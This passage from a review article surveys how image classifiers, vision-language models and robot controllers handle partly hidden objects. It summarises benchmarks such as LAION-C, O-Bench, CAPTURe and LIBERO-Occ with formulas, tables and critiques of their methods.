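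The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the same paper's accuracies at each intensity do not average to its published totals for these two distortions. They average 12.3% for Geometric Shapes and 45.4% for Stickers before fine-tuning, and 90.2% and 61.0% afterwards. Both the averages and the published totals show a large gain, so the conclusion that information remained still holds. At the highest intensity of Stickers, the fine-tuned model reached only 14.3%, so those pictures may contain almost nothing that this model could learn to use.

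Li and colleagues estimate that Geometric Shapes hides 62% of the object at the lowest intensity and 93% at the highest, and that Stickers hides 66% to 92%. They think that some models recognise the heavily covered pictures from the bits of background visible between the stickers. For example, a few patches of water make "fish" or "boat" a better guess than "chair". Using the background is a legitimate way to score well on this test, but a model that relies on it could fail to recognise a chair on a beach.

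### Why people lead on real occluders

On IRUO's photographs of objects more than half hidden by real occluders, people scored about three points higher than the best model. On LAION-C, models had a large lead over people, and several differences between the tests could explain the opposite results.

The choice of models most clearly affects the results. The best model in IRUO was Swin-B, and IRUO included no model like EVA-G. ResNet-50 trailed the average person by 13 points on Geometric Shapes and 22 on Stickers, so older networks do worse than people in both tests. It is not known whether EVA-G would also beat people on real occluders.

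Background cues probably favour models more in LAION-C than in Kassaw and colleagues' test. LAION-C's photographs include the surroundings, and its 16 classes range from snakes to bottles, which tend to appear in different places. Kassaw and colleagues cropped IRUO's images to the object and used mostly animals, so the background is less useful for identifying the object.

The occluders differ too. A real occluder often hides a single connected part of an animal and leaves the rest whole, whereas hundreds of stickers leave only small, scattered gaps. A network can combine evidence from all these gaps, while a person may see no recognisable part. The size of the pieces may also suit transformers, since in IRUO's experiment with regular patterns, Swin nearly matched people when the squares were as large as LAION-C's stickers. The stickers did mislead some models, though. When GPT-4o misclassified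 an image with stickers, it had typically named something shown on them.

People also had less time in LAION-C, which gave them 2.5 seconds to view each image, than in IRUO, whose sessions allowed about 18 seconds per image. Longer viewing would probably have raised their LAION-C scores, but 2.5 seconds is enough to look around a picture, so time alone is unlikely to account for a 41-point gap.

### Errors on different images

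Error consistency measures whether two observers succeed and fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would produce. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, and their successes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

*e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If the actual share is *o*, error consistency is

*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

*κ* is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than chance predicts. If a person is right 40% of the time and a model 80%, the agreement expected by chance, *e*, is 0.44. If they agree on 55% of the images, *κ* is 0.20.

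On LAION-C, the error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. Models and people each recognise some covered objects that the other misses, so higher accuracy than either achieves is possible on these pictures.

Even 0.4 may overstate the agreement. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of the images at a low intensity and 10% at a high one, and their errors are unrelated at each intensity. Then *κ* is 0 at each intensity but 0.64 when calculated over both together, because both observers are usually right at the low intensity and usually wrong at the high one. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with the full list of human responses, which would raise *κ* in this way if the list combines intensities. They also collected only one response per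 image, so LAION-C cannot be used to measure how well people agree with one another.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for other distortions. They reanalysed responses to photographs with reduced contrast, added noise, filtered detail and similar changes, with four people for each of 65 conditions. People have no fixed training set, so the researchers measured a distortion's unfamiliarity by how far it lowered human accuracy. They converted accuracy to logits and expressed the drop in units of the spread between people on undistorted photographs. They compared errors separately for moderate and severe distortions, and left out the conditions in which people could only guess.

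People agreed with one another about which images were hard more than they agreed with almost any model. Vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion. Under severe distortion, vision transformers' errors were about as human-like as those of vision-language models, while convolutional networks' errors were less so, with error consistency near zero for some types of noise and blur. Accuracy did not predict this order, since vision transformers were often more accurate than the other models when their errors were least human-like. None of the distortions hid part of an object, so it is unknown whether the order changes in the same way as occlusion increases.

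## Occlusion in vision-language models and robots

An image classifier only has to name a partly hidden object. A vision-language model may also have to answer questions about what hides it, and a robot controller may have to pick it up. "Handling occlusion" can therefore mean any of four abilities:

- naming an object from its visible part
- judging which object is in front of which
- inferring what the hidden region contains
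- acting on a target that the camera cannot fully see

Recognising a partly hidden object, judging its position and reaching for it are different abilities, and a model can have one but lack another. It may recognise a kettle from its spout while a cereal box hides the rest, yet fail to work out which of the two is in front, where the handle is, or how a robot's gripper should approach. A robot may also reach for the kettle correctly without recognising it, because the kettle stood in the same place in every training demonstration.

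### Naming vehicles after fine-tuning

Van Woerden and colleagues' study of military vehicles tests only whether models can name the vehicles. Its CLIP models, especially the convolutional one, lost more accuracy under fine patterns imitating snow than under a solid sliding edge. Patch size also seems to matter. A transformer with 32-pixel patches kept about ten points less of its accuracy under the snow patterns than one of equal size with 16-pixel patches, but the two did equally well under the sliding edge.

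The study also tested whether fine-tuning helps. It trained a larger CLIP transformer on 16 photographs of each vehicle type, adjusting either the last layer alone or the whole network. Training only the last layer lowered the share of accuracy kept under snow from 54.0% to 36.0%, and training the whole network lowered it to 44.5%. These drops do not necessarily mean the model became less robust, because the share is calculated by dividing by accuracy on uncovered images, which rose sharply. Multiplying the share by accuracy on uncovered images gives the average accuracy over all levels of cover, from none to the whole image.

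| Training | Uncovered images | Snow, share kept | Snow, average accuracy | Sliding edge, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these vehicles | 55.6 | 54.0 | 30.0 | 42.3 |
| Last layer only | 84.0 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 62.1 |
| Whole network | 93.3 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 70.3 |

All figures are percentages. Training the whole network improved average accuracy under both patterns. Training only the last layer improved it greatly under the sliding edge but not under snow, and with snow covering 30% of the image, accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.1%. One likely reason is that the last layer can only reweight features from earlier layers, and the snow has damaged those. Small differences in the table mean little, because the test set has only about 30 photographs per vehicle type and the paper's abstract gives 88.0% instead of 84.0% for the last-layer version on uncovered images.

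Larger models also did better. The smallest Perception Encoder model in the study kept 47.4% of its accuracy under snow, and the largest kept 71.4%. The largest also takes larger input images, so the gain may not come from its size alone.

### Boxes compared with blur and distortion

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) compared occlusion with other image changes. In their main comparison, nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families answered multiple-choice questions about pictures altered in 133 ways. Three kinds of alteration, each at three strengths, hide part of the picture with a central block, randomly placed blocks or a grid. The random blocks cover 5%, 15% or 25% of the picture. The setting for the central block rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If that number is a share of the picture's width and height, the largest block covers a quarter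 of the area.

The next table shows how many percentage points two of the models lost on MMBench, a broad test of questions about pictures. Without alterations, Molmo2-4B scored 88.5% and Qwen3-VL-30B scored 90.7%.

| Alteration | Molmo2-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Central block, strongest | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Glass blur, weakest | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Zoom blur, strongest | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Elastic distortion, strongest | 23.9 | 23.2 |
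| Upsampling, strongest | 33.1 | 29.4 |

The strongest central block lowered scores about as much as the weakest glass blur, which leaves the picture easy for a person to read. No occlusion setting lowered any of the nine models' scores by more than about 13 points, while the strongest upsampling, which enlarges the picture sixfold, lowered every model's score by at least 26. Saxena and colleagues attribute the loss from upsampling to interpolation artefacts. But enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so some of the loss may come from the way the software then crops or resizes it.

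The modest losses do not show that these models cope well with hidden objects, because the losses are averaged over questions that the blocks affect and questions that they don't. The blocks fall in the same places whatever the question is about. A block over the middle of a street scene has no effect on a question about a sign at the edge, but may make a question about the cyclist in the middle unanswerable.

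Some questions can also be answered without looking at the picture. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues ran every model with the images removed and compared each loss with the benefit of having an image at all:

share of visual benefit lost = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without images).

Molmo2-4B scores 44.9% on MMBench without images. Images add 43.6 points, and the central block removed 9.0 of them, or 21%. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, the same block lowered Gemma 3's score by only 5.6 points, but that was about half of the 10.8 points that images add. This proportion is rough because the sample had only 532 questions.

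*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on satellite images of military sites with random regions masked. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.2%, GPT-4o 81.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.1% and GPT-5.4 61.3%. These scores are hard to interpret without results for the same questions on unmasked images. GPT-5.4 also did much worse than the older GPT-4o at classifying unmasked scenes (41.2% against 77.2%), so its low score on masked images may have little to do with the masks.

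### O-Bench

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, introduced O-Bench, which tests whether models can judge what hides what and infer the hidden part. They started from photographs in which the target object was in full view. An image generator then produced a second object that would plausibly appear in the scene, and a program pasted it in front of the target or beside it. The hidden part of the target is therefore known exactly. From 40,000 composed images, they kept 1,365 that looked natural, dropping those in which the target was too heavily covered to recognise. The 4,588 questions are of five types:

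1. *Relation:* does one named object partly hide another, for example a sailboat a building?
2. *Presence:* is a named object partly hidden? The question does not mention what might hide it.
3. *Appearance:* which of four similar descriptions fits the whole object? The wrong ones differ mainly in the hidden part.
4. *Reasoning:* a question that requires the completed object and its surroundings, such as how many tyres a truck has.
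5. *Share:* what percentage of the object is hidden? The four answers are neighbouring ranges, each five points wide.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the 22 models and for people. Three volunteers answered 500 questions each.

| Question | Guessing | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 50 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Presence | 50 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
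| Appearance | 25 | 60.1 | 51.1 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
| Reasoning | 25 | 41.8 | 37.4 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| Share | 25 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
| Average | 35 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 22 models, 27 points below the average for people. The scores are from 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released much stronger models since.

Claude Opus 4 chose the right description of a partly hidden object far more often than chance, but did no better than chance at saying whether an object was partly hidden. GPT-4.1 was better than Claude Opus 4 at detecting occlusion but worse at choosing the right description.

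On the presence questions, most models answered "no" too often, and most of the open models missed more than half of the hidden objects. When the open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, they underestimated it 61% of the time. Accuracy also fell as more of the object was hidden. On the appearance questions, the 22 models averaged 57.3% accuracy when less than a fifth of the object was covered and 36.8% when at least two fifths were.

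Some of the "no" answers may be due to the question's wording. O-Bench counts an object as partly hidden if the other object overlaps it at all, and light occlusion is the most common kind in the dataset. A model that treats a truck with a post in front of its bumper as unobstructed gets the question wrong, even if it has detected the post. The wording is not unreasonable, since people evidently understood it as intended, but repeating the question with "even slightly" added would show how many of the errors come from a different threshold for what counts as hidden.

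Another weakness of the appearance questions is that Liu and colleagues compared the models only with people and with random guessing. Testing the models on the original, unobstructed photographs would also show how many errors come from failing to infer the hidden part and how many from confusing four similar descriptions. Testing them without any image would show how often general knowledge is enough to answer correctly, since most trucks of a given type have the same number of tyres.

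Larger models were not consistently better. InternVL3 scored 51.2% with 38 billion weights and 51.0% with 78 billion. Letting a model reason before answering raised the average score by about five points in all three models tested, but the gains varied by category. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 72.6% to 82.1% on relations but only from 76.6% to 76.9% on presence.

### Objects behind a black box

Two other tests ask about objects that are completely hidden, which is possible only when the rest of the scene gives them away. In *CAPTURe*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) covered part of a regular arrangement, such as rows of bread rolls, with a black box and asked for the total number, assuming that the pattern continues. The error for each picture is

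100 × |true count − answer| / (true count + answer),

so GPT-4o's answer of 16 for a tray of 20 rolls has an error of 11%.

GPT-4o's average counting error was 14.8% when a box covered part of each photograph and 13.3% on the same photographs without the box, so most of its error came from counting itself rather than from occlusion. The box affected Qwen2-VL much more, raising its error from 19.0% to 29.3%. People's error was 3.8% on a sample of the covered photographs.

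To separate vision from inference, Pothiraj and colleagues added the coordinates of the visible objects to the question as text. This reduced GPT-4o's error to 9.2%, and adding the coordinates of the hidden objects reduced it further, to 2.9%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could therefore count a list but had trouble reading positions from the picture and continuing the pattern. The test depends on regular arrangements, and *Beyond Visible Evidence* (2025) notes that continuing a pattern may be less reliable in natural scenes, where objects are arranged irregularly.

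In *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (November 2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues covered a rectangular area in photographs of grouped objects and asked models and people whether the rectangle hid at least one of the objects. In one picture, chairs form a complete circle and the rectangle lies outside it, so the answer should be "no". The test has 502 pictures in which the rectangle covers an object and 1,170 in which it covers only background. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of picture, was 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of eight models, and 99.4% for people.

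GPT-5.6 Terra missed 0.8% of the hidden objects, as few as people did, but reported an object in 10.7% of the rectangles that covered only background, compared with 0.3% for people. On average, the eight models missed 5.9% of the hidden objects and reported an object in 39.3% of the background-only rectangles. The models on O-Bench tended to answer "no" instead, so a general tendency towards either answer cannot explain both results.

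Lin and colleagues ran two controls on smaller open models. In the first, they asked the same question about a rectangle on a blank background. Two of the three models never reported an object there, and Qwen3-VL did in 11% of cases, compared with 41% for the photographs. The visible chairs therefore seem to prompt the wrong answer more than the question does. In the second, they gave the models the rectangle's exact coordinates, in case the errors came from locating it wrongly. One model improved by five points and the other two got worse, so poor localisation is not the main cause.

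Sometimes a scene doesn't show enough to determine what is hidden, and the right response is to say so. *TRAPSBench (2026)* includes 202 such occlusion questions. It concludes that vision-language models internally encode the need to withhold judgment but fail to express it in their answers.

### When the written explanation overrides the picture

A vision-language model can make a mistake about occlusion when it processes the image or when it writes its answer. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) separated these two kinds of error using pairs of drawings that differ only in which of two overlapping shapes is in front. A model that uses the picture should change its answer when one drawing replaces the other.

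The first experiment, on vision, tested whether models use overlap to judge which shape is nearer. Objects lower in a picture are often nearer to the camera, so a model can do well on many photographs without examining the overlap. Zhang balanced the shapes' heights and sizes so that neither predicted the answer. Among seven open models with up to 8 billion weights, only Molmo-7B-D (88.2%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (78.9%) clearly used the overlap. Four others named the lower shape as the nearer one in 85% to 96% of cases.

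In the second experiment, asking models to explain their reasoning before answering often made them less accurate. On one set of overlapping shapes, accuracy fell by 8 to 26 points for five of the seven models. Zhang ruled out some simple causes. Filler text of the same length, placed in a separate turn, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, and accuracy recovered by at most 0.8 points when the models were shown the picture again after their explanation.

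Zhang then kept a model's own explanation, removed its concluding sentence, and swapped the picture for its twin. The picture's effect is the probability that the model gives the original picture's correct answer when shown that picture, minus the probability that it gives the same answer when shown the twin. The effect is 100 points if the answer always follows the picture and 0 if the picture makes no difference. It was 76.5 points for Molmo-7B-D and 62.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B when the models answered directly, but only 8.9 and 8.4 when their explanations were already in place. Once these models have written which shape is in front, the picture has little influence on the answer.

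In 3,014 cases, a model answered correctly when it answered immediately but wrongly when it explained first. The explanation stated a false relation in 57% of these cases. In another 24%, the explanation stated the true relation but the model then picked the wrong option, mostly when the question reversed the relation, for example by asking what is "behind" after the explanation had said what is "in front". In some of the cases with a false statement, a simple classifier could still recover the true order from the network's internal activity at the incorrect word.

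The leading models of late 2026 are less prone to this. When Zhang swapped the picture, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture and abandoned their earlier text. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 stuck to their earlier text, as the smaller open models had. Zhang ran those three with reasoning switched off, so the difference may come from that setting rather than the models themselves.

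*CueClash (2026)*, a test of other spatial relations, shows how to measure the effect of wording. Claude Opus 5.5 judged relations between objects in three-dimensional scenes. It scored 50.3% from the question alone and 85.7% with the picture, so knowledge of language contributes little. Stating exact thresholds for each relation raised the score with the picture to 93.2%, eliminating about half of the original errors. Replacing the picture with coordinates and numerical definitions raised the score to 99.0%, so much of the remaining error came from misreading positions in the picture. Running the same comparison on O-Bench's presence questions would show how much their wording matters.

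### Robot arms with a blocked camera

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning a camera image and an instruction, such as "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside", into movements. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such models with an obstructed view. They took simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard test of robot arms, and placed an extra object between the main camera and something the task requires. They replayed a recorded demonstration in each altered scene and kept only the scenes where it still succeeded, which left 2,000 tasks, 500 in each of four groups.

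The table gives success rates in per cent when the robot has only the main camera. The last three columns divide the occluded tasks by whether the extra object hides the item to be picked up, its destination, or both. Li and colleagues propose VIM as a remedy, and the other controllers date from 2024 and 2025.

| Controller | No occluder | All occluded tasks | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
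|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 40.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |
| π0 | 89.3 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 |
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |
| VIM | 90.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 91.3 | 35.4 |

The five existing controllers lost between 31 and 52 points. UniVLA was the least successful of them without occluders and the most successful with them, so a better standard score did not mean a better occluded score here, although it usually does for classifiers. Five controllers with standard scores within eight points of each other are too few to establish that controllers follow a different rule.

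Hiding the object reduced success far more than hiding the destination. Li and colleagues explain that a gripper has to close on an object precisely, whereas a bowl can land anywhere within a fairly large area. Task length may also partly explain the last column, if the group with the longest tasks contains more of the scenes where both the object and the destination are hidden. The existing controllers succeeded only 16% to 23% of the time in that group.

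Severity is the share of the target's visible area that the occluder hides. If a bowl takes up 2,000 pixels in the original image and 500 in the obstructed one, the severity is 0.75. Li and colleagues call the lowest quarter of severities in each group light and the highest quarter heavy. In the group that varies objects, most existing controllers did much worse with heavy occlusion than with light, and in the group that varies goals, several failed almost completely with heavy occlusion. Because the labels are relative to each group, light occlusion extends to 37% of the target in one group and to 60% in another.

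An added object could also cause failures by blocking the arm or making the scene unfamiliar. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps separate these causes from a blocked view. The wrist camera raised success by 2 to 8 points in the original scenes, but it raised the success of existing controllers by 22 to 46 points in the occluded scenes, so much of their loss came from missing visual information.

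VIM, short for Viewpoint Imagination, tries to do without the second camera. It is built on the same underlying model as UniVLA and works in two steps. From the main image and the instruction, it generates the picture that a wrist camera might show. It then chooses its movements from both pictures. Writing *o* for the real image, *v* for the imagined one, *l* for the instruction and *a* for the action, the model learns

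*p*(*v*, *a* | *o*, *l*) = *p*(*v* | *o*, *l*) × *p*(*a* | *o*, *v*, *l*).

The model trains on pairs of real images from the two cameras and learns to predict the second camera's image from the main camera's. At test time, it needs only the main camera.

VIM succeeded in 65.1% of the occluded tasks, eight percentage points more than UniVLA. The imagined pictures seem to be useful in themselves, because giving them to UniVLA raised its success rate from 55% to 62% in a smaller trial of 400 runs. But the pictures have to be good, because a version of VIM that skipped the initial training in predicting the second view succeeded only 36% of the time, well below UniVLA without imagined pictures.

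Like other ways of filling in hidden parts, an imagined view adds no new information about the scene. With a real wrist camera, VIM succeeded in 74.0% of the occluded tasks, nine points more than with an imagined view but 19 points less than its 93.0% in the original scenes. Some of that 19-point gap may be due to the extra object itself, and some to moments when the wrist camera could not see the target either. The tests took place entirely in simulation, where images have no sensor noise and objects behave predictably, so success rates on real robots may differ.
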